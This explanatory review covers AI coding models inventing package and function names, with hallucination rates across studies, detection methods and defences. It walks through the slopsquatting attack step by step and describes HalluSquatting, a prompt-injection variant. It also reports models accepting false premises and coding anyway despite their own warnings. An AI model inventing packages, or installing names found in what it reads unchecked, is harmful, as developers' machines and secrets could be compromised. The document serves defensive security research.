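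The code in an answer doesn't always show which packages it needs, so Spracklen and colleagues gathered names in three ways. They searched the answers for install commands, but only 7% of the answers contained any. They showed each piece of code to the model that had written it and asked which packages it required. They also asked the model which packages would be useful for the original question. They compared the names with lists of the packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024.

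The models gave 2.23 million names, counting repeats, and 440,445 of these (19.7%) matched no package. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all versions of GPT, and 21.7% for the 13 open models. The overall rate is close to the open models' average because those models made up most of the sample. The GPT models produced fewer than 20,000 of the invented names.

Spracklen and colleagues presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, so the results can look newer than they are. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) still presented the figure as current more than two years after the test.

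Rates also depend on what researchers count. Lanyado reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that, in an earlier test, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended at least one invented package for almost 30% of 457 questions. Spracklen and colleagues found that the same model invented about 6% of its Python packages. The two studies used different questions, and Lanyado counted answers while Spracklen and colleagues counted packages. Suppose a model answers ten questions and names five packages in each answer. If two of the 50 packages don't exist and they appear in different answers, 4% of the packages are invented, but 20% of the answers contain an invented package.

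### Rates in 2026

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The table gives the share of package mentions that were invented and the share of answers with at least one invented package. A name that appears in two answers counts as two mentions.

| Model | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | All mentions | Answers |
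|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by mention and the lowest by answer, mainly because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Excluding those questions, about 3.1% of its answers contained an invented package, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rate by answer. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to save money, which may also have affected its results.

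DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, invents package names about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed among leading models. Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% in Python for eight models, several of them small and open. Nearly half of the packages named by a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did not exist.

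Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are level with the best commercial models of 2024. That is true of the overall rates, but the two languages have moved in different directions:

| Models | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT models (Spracklen and colleagues) | 3.59–5.76% | 4.00–8.65% |
| Open models (Spracklen and colleagues) | 13.63–26.12% | 14.93–35.71% |
| Five models of 2026 (Churilov) | 4.38–5.95% | 1.67–2.93% |

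In JavaScript, every 2026 model invents package names at a lower rate than the best GPT model of 2024, but in Python none has a lower rate than GPT-4 Turbo had. Some of this change may come from the method, since Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list packages, whereas Churilov took the names from install commands and import statements in the models' answers.

The rate also depends on what the models are asked. The five models together invented 2.3% of the packages they mentioned on popular Stack Overflow questions from before 2023, and 5.4% on tasks that Llama 2 had written about packages popular in 2023. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, a sample of ordinary Python tasks from BigCodeBench and found almost no invented packages. They call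 the problem a "tail risk", meaning it is rare in everyday work and concentrated in unusual requests. A developer who sticks to well-known libraries will probably see far fewer invented names than the table suggests.

None of these rates describes a current agent at work. Churilov tested single answers from models that couldn't look anything up, whereas an agent can search a registry or notice that an installation has failed. The sample also lacks newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5. The questions have been public since January 2025, so some models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low.

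### Why `import cv2` is not an error

To count invented packages, researchers have to decide which names are package names. Python programs import modules, whose names can differ from the name of the package that contains them. For example, `import cv2` loads OpenCV, an image-processing library, but the package on PyPI is called `opencv-python`. A script that looks for a package called `cv2` could wrongly count it as invented.

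Churilov handles this with a public list that matches about 1,150 common import names to their packages. If a name appears only in import statements and the list links it to an existing package, the code is correct. If the name also appears in an install command, it is still treated as possibly invented, because pip, Python's installer, looks for a package with exactly that name.

Some other names drop out before any lookup. These include fragments of file paths, names that the registries' rules forbid, and modules that come with Python or with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Churilov then checks each remaining name in four steps:

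1. Query the registry in two independent ways.
2. Repeat both queries at least 12 hours later.
3. Treat the package as absent only if all four queries find nothing. If the two methods disagree, the name counts as unknown.
4. If the package exists, compare its creation date with the date of the model's answer. A package that is older than the answer was real all along. If it is newer, the model invented the name and somebody registered it afterwards.

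Earlier versions of the paper lacked most of these checks. They used fixed lists of packages from 2025 and counted import names as package names. The corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098:

| Reason for removing a mention | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Import name of a real package | 189 |
| Package already existed when the model answered | 51 |
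| Name that the registry would reject | 44 |
| Status unknown | 11 |
| Spelling variant of a real package | 1 |

Import names accounted for the largest correction for all five models. In other studies, built-in modules can cause a similar error. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reports an average Python rate of 32.3% across its eight models if modules such as `json` count as missing packages, and 24.7% if they don't. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each study treats import names and built-in modules.

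Churilov's own count still has errors in both directions. The list of import names leaves out rarer packages, so some correct imports count as inventions. The method also misses packages named in requirements files or in commands for installers other than pip and npm, and it counts a name as real if an attacker had registered it before the test.

### Names that several models invent

Attackers benefit most from package names that models invent repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented package and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Many invented names are therefore predictable, at least when the same model gets the same question.

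In that study, 81% of the invented names came up in only one model's output. Churilov also found limited overlap between most pairs of models, but all five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python packages and 16 for JavaScript packages. These make up about 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but 42% of all invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered a few of them could reach users of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek at once.

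Just over half of the 104 names differ from a registered package by a single character. In Spracklen and colleagues' larger collection of invented Python names, only 13% were within two characters of a real package, and nearly half differed by six or more. Names that many models share may therefore look more like ordinary misspellings than other invented names do. Chance explains part of the resemblance, because PyPI and npm have about five million registered names and a short invented name will often be close to one of them.

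Not all of the 104 names are available to an attacker. Four begin with a scope, a prefix that a single organisation controls on npm. Socket, a company that checks packages for malware, judged that the other 12 JavaScript names could be registered. PyPI bans some names, and its security team reported that 41 Python names on an earlier version of the list were open to registration. Churilov has not updated that number for the current list.

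### How slopsquatting works

Slopsquatting means registering a package under a name that models are known to invent. According to Hillah and colleagues, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word in April 2025 from "AI slop" and "typosquatting". Typosquatting is an older attack that relies on people mistyping the name of a popular package.

Suppose a developer at the online shop wants to print invoices as PDF files. An attack could proceed like this:

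1. The attacker asks one or more models many ordinary programming questions and collects the packages they name.
2. The attacker looks the names up and keeps those that don't exist, preferably ones that recur.
3. The attacker registers a package under one of these names and puts malicious code in it.
4. The developer asks an assistant for code to create the invoices, and the assistant's answer includes the invented name.
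5. The developer, or an agent acting for them, runs the install command. The registry supplies the attacker's package, because it now has exactly the requested name.
6. The malicious code runs on the developer's computer, where it could read the shop's payment keys from `.env`.

The attacker never has to contact the developer or tamper with the model. Anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads. The main expense is querying the models, which Churilov estimates cost about $1,160 for the whole five-model test.

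Steps 4 and 5 are less certain. The model has to invent the same name again in answer to someone else's question, and the developer or agent has to install the package without examining it. Once the name is registered in step 3, checking that the package exists no longer reveals that the model made it up.

### Do the names get registered?

Somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) by 7 November 2026, about six months after the test. If the registered names appeared as often as the others, roughly one answer in 3,000 or 4,000 would have included one of them.

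Most of the 25 packages may be harmless. Churilov classified them mainly from their registry records and did not inspect the code in 22 of them:

| What Churilov found | Packages |
|---|---|
| Published package, contents not inspected | 22 |
| Malware, since removed by npm | 1 |
| Empty package that its publisher calls a reservation | 1 |
| Empty package under a name printed in an earlier version of the paper | 1 |

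Registering an invented name does not prove bad intent. Researchers and defenders also register names to keep attackers from using them, and ordinary developers may have picked some of these names for their own projects. The one malicious package is better evidence of an attack, but its registry record doesn't show whether the attacker got the name from a model.

An accident let Churilov test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. The list of names that all five models invented went online on 30 April 2026, one day after Churilov had reported it privately to PyPI and Socket, and stayed public until 7 November. During that time, people registered one of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%).

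For a fairer comparison, Churilov matched published names with unpublished names of similar length and frequency that exactly four of the five models had invented. None of the 87 published names was registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished names. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 6.9-point decrease to a 2.5-point increase, so there was no detectable effect, but the groups were so small that the test could reliably have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more. Few attackers may have seen the list, since people downloaded the public archive only 20 times and only one outside copy of the repository appeared on GitHub.

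### Suggested names with a malware history

At least 23 package names suggested by the models had been used for malware before the test. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the packages with empty placeholders. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages no longer exist.

Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting. That seems less true of the npm names, because a placeholder stops attackers from registering them. When Socket reviewed the earlier list, it judged a name with such a placeholder non-exploitable. The PyPI names could be more dangerous if the registry lets people reuse them.

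The malware records also call for some caution. They come from OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages. According to OpenSourceMalware, bug bounty researchers, who look for security flaws in return for rewards, accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV between October 2024 and January 2025. Some of the 23 names may therefore have hosted a researcher's test. Others may have been typosquats aimed at people, unrelated to AI.

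### Tests with harmless packages

The best-known invented package name is `huggingface-cli`, which is also the name of a command-line tool from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The correct command to install the tool is `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Models repeatedly suggested `pip install huggingface-cli` instead, but no package had that name. In a 2024 test, Lanyado, then at the company Lasso Security, registered the name and uploaded an empty package.

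The reported number of downloads varies. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* and ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* both give about 30,000 in three months, while *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024. Automatic scanners download new packages too, so Lanyado uploaded a second dummy package to estimate how many downloads came from people.

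Even genuine downloads don't show that a model was responsible, because someone who knew the tool's name could easily have guessed the same command. The evidence that the wrong name spread into real projects is stronger. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes instructions in which Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, told users to install Lanyado's package. If the package had contained malware, anyone who followed those instructions would have installed the malware.

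A second case shows how an invented name can spread without a model inventing it again. On 14 January 2026, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered `react-codeshift` on npm to keep attackers from taking it. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* reports that 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to install the package, although nobody had published it before then. The instructions were in agent skills, which are files that tell an agent how to do a particular job.

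The name combines two real package names, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Aikido, Eriksen's company, traced it to a single commit containing 47 skills written by a language model. Developers copied the files from project to project, and one version was translated into Japanese. Eriksen registered the name with an empty package and saw downloads. A more accurate model would not have prevented them, because the agents were following written instructions.

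Researchers at an Israeli startup tested the same weakness on company websites in August 2026, according to Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*. They examined 8,265 `llms.txt` and `llms-full.txt` files, which websites provide for AI models to read. On 120 sites, these files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that contacted their server when run. The server received the first response within an hour.

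TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* attributes the bad references to hallucinated or outdated documentation, so an unknown number of the names may have belonged to real packages or domains that no longer existed. The test is good evidence that agents install packages without checking who owns them, but it does not measure how often models invent names.

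In July 2026, other researchers described an attack called HalluSquatting, which combines an invented name with prompt injection (hiding instructions for a model in text that it reads). Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* explains that an agent that fetches a resource under an invented name for a user may find an attacker's instructions there and run the attacker's code. The attack isn't limited to packages, because other downloads can also mislead an agent.

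### Near misses and real malware

Some cases involve malware, but none of the accounts below identifies a victim who lost data or money because a model invented a package name.

The least serious outcome is a failed installation. In an example from Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting*, ChatGPT generated a web application that crashed. ChatGPT then recommended installing a missing package, but PyPI had no package with that name. An attacker who had registered that name first could have run code on the user's computer.

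According to Churchill, who retells an August 2026 report from The Register, a coding agent recommended a package containing malware to an engineer at the software company Softjourn. Softjourn requires its staff to check every package that an AI recommends. The engineer looked at the source on GitHub, found a repository only a few days old with almost no downloads, and did not install the package. Churchill says the model had invented the name and an attacker had already registered it. That is plausible, but the account doesn't name the package or the model, so outsiders can't confirm the order of events.

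The malicious npm package `unused-imports` is a stronger case. Its name resembles that of `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, a legitimate tool that finds unused imports. Xygeni says that models suggested the shorter name by mistake, and that installations continued after npm put the package under a security hold. Those installations don't show how many of the requests came from AI, because a person could also leave off the `eslint-plugin-` prefix.

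OpenSourceMalware says attackers used another npm package to exploit a name that models had invented. The package had 168,000 downloads and was still available, although people had reported it. That count includes automatic downloads and does not measure how many computers the package harmed.

An assistant can also recommend a malicious package without inventing its name. In February 2026, a commit co-authored by Claude Opus added a new package to a cryptocurrency trading agent. VPNCentral's *Claude-assisted commit adds PromptMink malware to crypto trading agent* reports that this package loaded a second one, which contained malware designed to steal secrets. Both packages already existed, and the attackers had hidden the malware behind the one that looked useful.

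## When and why do models invent functions and packages?

Models are most likely to invent a function or package when the request already names one that sounds real but doesn't exist. In a 2026 test with such requests, open models in every size group usually wrote code for the fictional item instead of pointing out that it didn't exist. Models also make up names unprompted, apparently more often when a question concerns an obscure library or when they write code before looking at the project. The reasons are less certain, because researchers have tested few of the proposed causes directly.

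### Invented, misplaced and outdated names

A call can fail because the name never existed, because it belongs to another library or language, or because it belongs to another version of the same library. In Python, the failures look like this:

| Problem | Example | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing method | `df.remove_nulls()`, which the data library pandas lacks | `AttributeError` |
| Wrong parameter | `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` | `TypeError` |
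| Missing module | `from sklearn.neural import DeepClassifier` | `ImportError` |
| Name from another library | `from numpy import dataframe`, although data frames belong to pandas | `ImportError` |
| Name from another version | `torch.compile()` in PyTorch before version 2.0 | `AttributeError` |

These examples come from *Delulu* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026), *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) and the literature review by Gao and colleagues. The `sumBy` in the online shop's code is also a misplaced name, because the function exists in Lodash but not on JavaScript arrays.

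Python raises the same `AttributeError` whether a model made up a method or the library removed it, so a developer has to check the library's history to find out which happened.

An invented parameter may cause no error, because many Python functions accept any named argument. For this reason, Erfanian and colleagues found only 22 usable Python cases among the 435 parameter errors in their benchmark. Plain JavaScript also ignores extra arguments. If an assistant writes `deliveryFee(order, { express: true })` and `deliveryFee` takes only an order, the customer is charged the standard fee and nobody sees an error. TypeScript's checker would report the extra argument.

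Many wrong calls involve no invention. Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, sort the mistakes into four types:

- **Hallucination:** the method or parameter doesn't exist.
- **Intent misuse:** the function is real but does the wrong job. One model used NumPy's `abs`, which makes each number in a list positive, where the code needed the length of a vector.
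- **Missing item:** the model leaves out a required call or argument.
- **Redundancy:** the model adds a pointless call, such as `initialize()` after a method that has already done the initialising.

### Rates from 2024

Zhuo and colleagues also measured how often models made these mistakes. They hid method names and parameters in Python and Java code from GitHub and asked three models to fill them in. They then labelled a sample of the answers that differed from the developer's code. The last column of this table, for Python method names, multiplies the other two:

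| Model | Answers that differed from the developer's | Share of those labelled hallucination | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot (2024) | 36.3% | 33.0% | 12% |
| StarCoder-7B | 24.4% | 40.9% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 14.6% | 29.4% | 4% |

The figures in the middle column are easy to misquote as shares of all generated code. Even the figures in the last column may be too high, because the hallucination label also covers real methods and parameters that the task doesn't require. The experiments began in early 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

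### Rates for newer models

Fan and colleagues tested models from late 2025 on 200 coding questions in Python, Scala, R and Elixir, each with two follow-up questions. They measured the share of answers with at least one invented install command, import or function call. They used GPT-5-mini with web search to judge the answers.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7% | 29.0% |
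| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 74.6% | Not tested |

These rates are far above the 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions that Churilov found to be invented, partly because a single bad call counts against a whole answer. The questions also make invention more likely. For one of them, the model must list five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, which servers use to pass updates to one another. A model that can name only three real ones has to say so or make up the rest.

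Web search halved the rate for GPT-5.2 but didn't help Claude Opus 4.5. Rates fell as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to narrower later questions, such as requests to fix one function, which leave less room for invention.

Newer versions have since replaced the commercial models in the table. The main comparison between the automatic judge and human reviewers used research questions, where the judge checks one claim at a time, so it provides little evidence about how accurate the judge is on code.

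### Agents that can run their code

An agent that runs its code will often discover an invented name, but doing so takes time. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent on problems from open-source Python projects, looking for actions that relied on something missing from the agent's environment, such as a file, module or function. At least one such action appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones.

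Much of that gap arises because failed runs are longer, averaging about 30 actions compared with about 16 for successful runs. The rates per action are closer, at 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones.

Most of these actions did not involve a hallucinated API. Wrong file paths and folders accounted for 43% of them, and badly formed commands to the agent's own tools made up most of another 15%. Errors in Python imports and symbols accounted for the other 42% and affected about 23% of all runs, but this category also includes real packages that nobody had installed. In one typical case, the agent imported `env` from a module that offers only `Env`, and could have found the right name by looking at the file.

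When an agent recovered from a failed command, it took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens to make a working attempt. In 30% of the cases that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never retried the command. The figures come from one harness and an existing public collection of runs, so current agents may do better.

Running code reveals an invented name only if the program reaches it, and the shop's two tests never reached the call to `sumBy`.

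### Names from older versions

An outdated name differs from an invented one because it once worked. Suppose the shop's payment library renamed `charge` to `createPayment` in version 3. A model that learned from code written for version 2 may suggest `charge`, which works in projects that still use version 2 but fails in those that use version 3. Alternatively, the library might keep the old name for a while but mark it as deprecated, meaning its maintainers advise against using it. The code would then pass its tests until an upgrade removed the old name.

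Researchers have little data on how often models use outdated or deprecated calls, because their methods tend to exclude them. Zhuo and colleagues did not label outdated calls, since a snippet doesn't show which version of a library a project uses. Erfanian and colleagues left out deprecated calls because they wanted errors they could confirm by running the code.

Shan and colleagues attribute only 4 of the 9,595 faulty actions to a wrong version of Python or of a package. But a function that a library has removed looks the same at run time as one that never existed, so some of the 1,677 actions that relied on missing functions and other symbols may have used names that were once correct.

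### Phantom symbols in API migration

API migration means moving code from an old API to its replacement. In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) found that models given the right new API still invent parts of the code needed to connect to it. The researchers call the invented names phantom symbols.

One of their examples comes from Android's `MediaPlayer`, which plays audio and video. The old method, `setAudioStreamType`, takes a single number. Its replacement, `setAudioAttributes`, takes an object that the program first has to assemble with a helper called a builder. In simplified form, the model's migration looked like this:

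```java
// before
player.setAudioStreamType(AudioManager.STREAM_MUSIC);

// after
AudioAttributes attributes = new AudioAttributes.Builder()
    .setStreamType(AudioManager.STREAM_MUSIC)              // Builder has no such method
    .setContentType(AudioAttributes.CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM)   // no such constant
    .build();
player.setAudioAttributes(attributes);
```

The last line calls the correct new method, but the object it passes can't be built. According to Tileria and colleagues, `setStreamType` belongs to the older `AudioManager` class. The constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM` doesn't exist anywhere, although `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC` does. The model seems to have joined the prefix of the new constants to a word from the old API.

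Tileria and colleagues gave 51 Android migrations to two open models and named both the old and the new API in each prompt:

| Model | Failed migrations | Failures with an invented symbol | Symbols missing from the whole API | Members missing from the object in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 of 51 | 26 | 15 | 28 |
| Codestral-22B | 36 of 51 | 21 | 12 | 25 |

The last two columns count individual symbols, so one migration can add several. In most of the mistakes, the model used a method or other member that the object doesn't have, like `setStreamType` in the example. To find such an error, a reviewer has to know what type of object each step returns.

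The broken code can look almost right. One of Qwen's migrations contained a phantom symbol but scored 0.96 out of 1 on CodeBLEU, a measure of how closely code matches a reference solution. The Java compiler would still have rejected both errors in the `MediaPlayer` example. The failure rates are for hard cases, because Tileria and colleagues favoured migrations that require new objects over simple renames. They also tested only two open models, both well behind the current leaders.

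### Requests for things that don't exist

Dasu and colleagues, who proposed the debugger test for telling errors from hallucinations, also measured how models respond to impossible requests. They wrote 270 of these in six programming languages and gave them to 17 open models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. They added 91 similar requests that a model could fulfil, to check that a model that seemed cautious wasn't refusing everything.

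Some of the impossible requests contradict a mathematical result. One is for an exact count of the different items in a data stream, using a fixed amount of memory however many different items there are. Others involve something that could exist but doesn't, such as the Rust package `serde_ultra`. A good response points out the problem and may suggest a real alternative.

The models hallucinated in 54% of their responses to the impossible requests and refused in 31%. The other 15% were sound answers without a refusal, such as code that silently corrected a misspelled package name. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses, and its verdicts matched human labels for 94% of a sample of 138.

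Larger models were much better at recognising impossible algorithms, but only somewhat better at recognising fictional software:

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent packages and features | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

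A model can't work out from general rules whether somebody has published a package called `serde_ultra`. It must either have learned the registry's contents or look them up. By contrast, a model can learn from textbooks and papers that some algorithms are impossible, and apply that to a new request.

These groups differ in age and compression as well as size. The smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, the largest from 2025 and 2026, and Dasu and colleagues ran all those with up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form. Two OpenAI models give a cleaner comparison because they share a training recipe. gpt-oss-120B hallucinated on 26% of the theoretical impossibilities and 80% of the fictional software, compared with 30% and 79% for gpt-oss-20B.

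DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model in the test, accepted all 22 fictional npm and Rust packages. When asked to load settings with the nonexistent npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`, it gave an install command, options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models accepted that name. MiniMax-M3 did best on fictional software, with a rate of 31%, but on 28 of the 361 prompts it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and gave no answer.

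The models caught or corrected 86% of misspelled names of real packages, but accepted 94% of fictional npm packages, whose names had no visible flaw. They also accepted 87% of fictional Rust packages, 63% of fictional Python modules and 33% of fictional Java APIs. When models chose the packages themselves, Churilov found the opposite order for Python and JavaScript, with more invented names in Python. A model's tendency to accept false names therefore doesn't predict how often it will invent them.

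Phrasing also seemed to matter. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests that began "For our internal docs, write a short...", but on 43% or 44% of those worded as a learner's question or a quick question. The gap is 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 34). Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of the gap may come from differences between the requests themselves. Mentioning a deadline or a request from a tech lead produced rates in between, so pressure doesn't seem to explain the effect. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models are more compliant when the work sounds already approved.

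Dasu and colleagues tested no closed frontier models, so the rates may not apply to current versions of Claude, GPT or Gemini. The requests for fictional software also supplied the false name, so the results show how readily models accept someone else's mistake rather than how often they invent names in ordinary work. Accepting such mistakes is a real risk when a developer misremembers a package or an agent reads faulty instructions.

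### Proposed causes

The best-tested cause is a request that assumes something exists when it doesn't. In the benchmark by Dasu and colleagues, the solvable requests differ from impossible ones by a small edit, such as replacing a fictional Rust package with a real one. Models hallucinated in only 5% of their responses to the solvable requests, so the false premise accounts for most of the failures. They wrongly refused one of 1,547 solvable requests. They seem to comply by default, whether or not what they were asked to use exists.

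Some of the hallucinations on solvable requests involved made-up methods of real packages, such as `Jose.JWS.sign` in the `jose` package.

Another likely cause is that training data contains few examples of rare or recently changed libraries. Fan and colleagues found more invented function calls than invented imports or install commands. They suggest that function names are often repeated online, while details of how functions behave usually appear only in full source texts and so are less common in training data. Gao and colleagues make a similar argument about private code, which may be missing from training data entirely.

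The evidence for this cause is indirect, and the results of two experiments seem to conflict on imports. Erfanian and colleagues asked 11 open models to fill gaps in code from GitHub, and imports were hardest for the Qwen2.5-Coder models at every size. The largest of these filled 77% of the import gaps correctly, compared with 85% to 91% of the other kinds. Invented calls can still outnumber invented imports, because a typical program contains many more calls than imports. Neither experiment compared popular libraries with obscure ones, or the same library before and after a change. A failed completion can also be an ordinary mistake, so the failure rates in *Delulu* are not rates of invention.

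Fan and colleagues tested the effect of rarity more directly, but not on code. They asked models short questions about little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented, and tended to guess when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that obscure items do appear in the training data, though rarely, so a guess has some chance of being right.

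That seems to conflict with how readily other models accept fictional packages. Those models may accept a name like `dotenv-vault-lite` because it contains the name of a real package, `dotenv`, and so seems familiar. Nobody has tested this, and the two studies used different models and kinds of question.

Models may also assemble names from common conventions. A library with `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC` could easily have `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`. In an example from Zhuo and colleagues, a model invented `setCubic` in a program that also uses a real method called `setQuintic`. The package name `react-codeshift`, which joins parts of two real names, fits the pattern too. These examples make the explanation plausible, but they were picked after the fact. To test it, researchers could create libraries with regular and irregular naming schemes, show models part of each, and compare how often the models invent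 further names.

Some invented names may start as informal ones, though this is conjecture. People often refer to a tool by its command or nickname instead of its package name, as with `huggingface-cli`, and models trained on the same web pages could all learn the wrong name. The 104 package names that all five of Churilov's models invented are consistent with this explanation, but also with the models independently applying the same naming patterns. Searching a model's training data for the invented names could help separate the two explanations, but that requires access to the data.

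Training may also encourage guessing. Gao and colleagues cite the argument that many tests of language models give credit for a correct guess but none for admitting uncertainty. In 19% of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues recorded, the model output a warning that the item might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. These cases show that missing knowledge is not the whole explanation, but they don't show that test scoring is the cause.

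More reasoning does not reliably stop guessing. On Fan and colleagues' coding questions, it reduced GPT-5's guessing rate from 50.3% to 41.2%, but DeepSeek V3.2's rate was higher with reasoning (74.6%) than without it (67.8%).

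## Which checks catch hallucinated packages and functions?

No single check catches both hallucinated functions and hallucinated packages. A type checker or a test run can catch an invented function, and a registry lookup can catch a package that doesn't exist. But the lookup succeeds once an attacker has registered the invented name. Developers then have to rely on other signs, such as the package's age, or allow only approved packages.

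The table lists the checks in the order in which code usually meets them:

| Check | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the model's output | Each package name, as the model writes it, with a list of real packages | Names outside install commands, and listed names that belong to an attacker |
| Documentation in the prompt | Nothing; it only gives the model facts to use | Anything the model gets wrong anyway |
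| Static analysis | Calls in the code with declared names and types | Calls on values whose type is unknown |
| Registry lookup | Package names with the registry's records | Invented functions, and names an attacker has registered |
| Installation | The same as a registry lookup | The same, and the package's code may already have run |
| Running the code | Each executed line with the software actually installed | Lines that never run |

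### Limits on the model's output

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. In constrained decoding, the software that runs the model sets some candidates' probabilities to zero so that the model can't choose them. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses this method to stop models from writing package names that PyPI doesn't list.

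PackMonitor activates only when the model writes `pip install` in a code block. It then compares the unfinished package name with a list of 706,618 PyPI packages and blocks every token that couldn't lead to one of them. If the list held only `pdfkit`, `pdfminer` and `pdfplumber`, a model that had written `pdf` could continue with `kit`, `miner` or `plumber`, but it couldn't write `genius` or end the name at `pdf`.

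Liu and colleagues tested the tool on five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages that the models named did not exist, and the tool reduced this to zero for all five, as its design guarantees. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, or 0.06 to 0.58 seconds. Preparing the list takes about 4.4 seconds, but the tool does this once and then loads the result in under a tenth of a second. The models' scores on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, did not change.

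Fine-tuning had a much bigger drawback. Spracklen and colleagues had retrained two of these models on answers without invented packages. On their questions, this lowered DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on the HumanEval coding benchmark fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

PackMonitor's guarantee covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers, so it doesn't check names in a requirements file or in an agent's other work. It also needs access to the model's token probabilities, so the company that runs a closed model would have to add it. A model that can't write the nonexistent name `pdfgenius` might instead choose a real package that does something else, and the tests would have missed this error because they counted only names that don't exist.

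Functions are harder to restrict because no registry lists them all. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) built a grammar of permitted calls from docstrings, the descriptions included in the code of Python libraries. They used it to restrict three small open models on three benchmarks. The share of answers with a library hallucination fell in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and rose in the other three. The share of correct answers fell in six of the nine.

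Docstrings are often incomplete, so the grammar can block valid code. Restricting the output also raised the average response time from 22 to 35 seconds. In one example, the grammar stopped a model from passing a nonexistent parameter to a plotting function, but the replacement code still didn't draw the requested plot.

### Documentation supplied to the model

Another approach is to put correct names in the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant parts to the user's question. Liu and colleagues tried this with the names of real packages. The rate of invented packages fell from 8.4% to 5.8% for DeepSeek-Coder. It changed by less than a percentage point for the other four models, including a slight rise for Qwen2.5-Coder.

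Asking each model to review its own package names lowered the hallucination rate for all five, though never to zero. Combining the review with retrieval lowered CodeLlama's rate from 6.3% to 1.3%. But CodeLlama also named far fewer packages, 231 instead of 1,004, so its rate may have fallen because it suggested less, rather than because it had better information.

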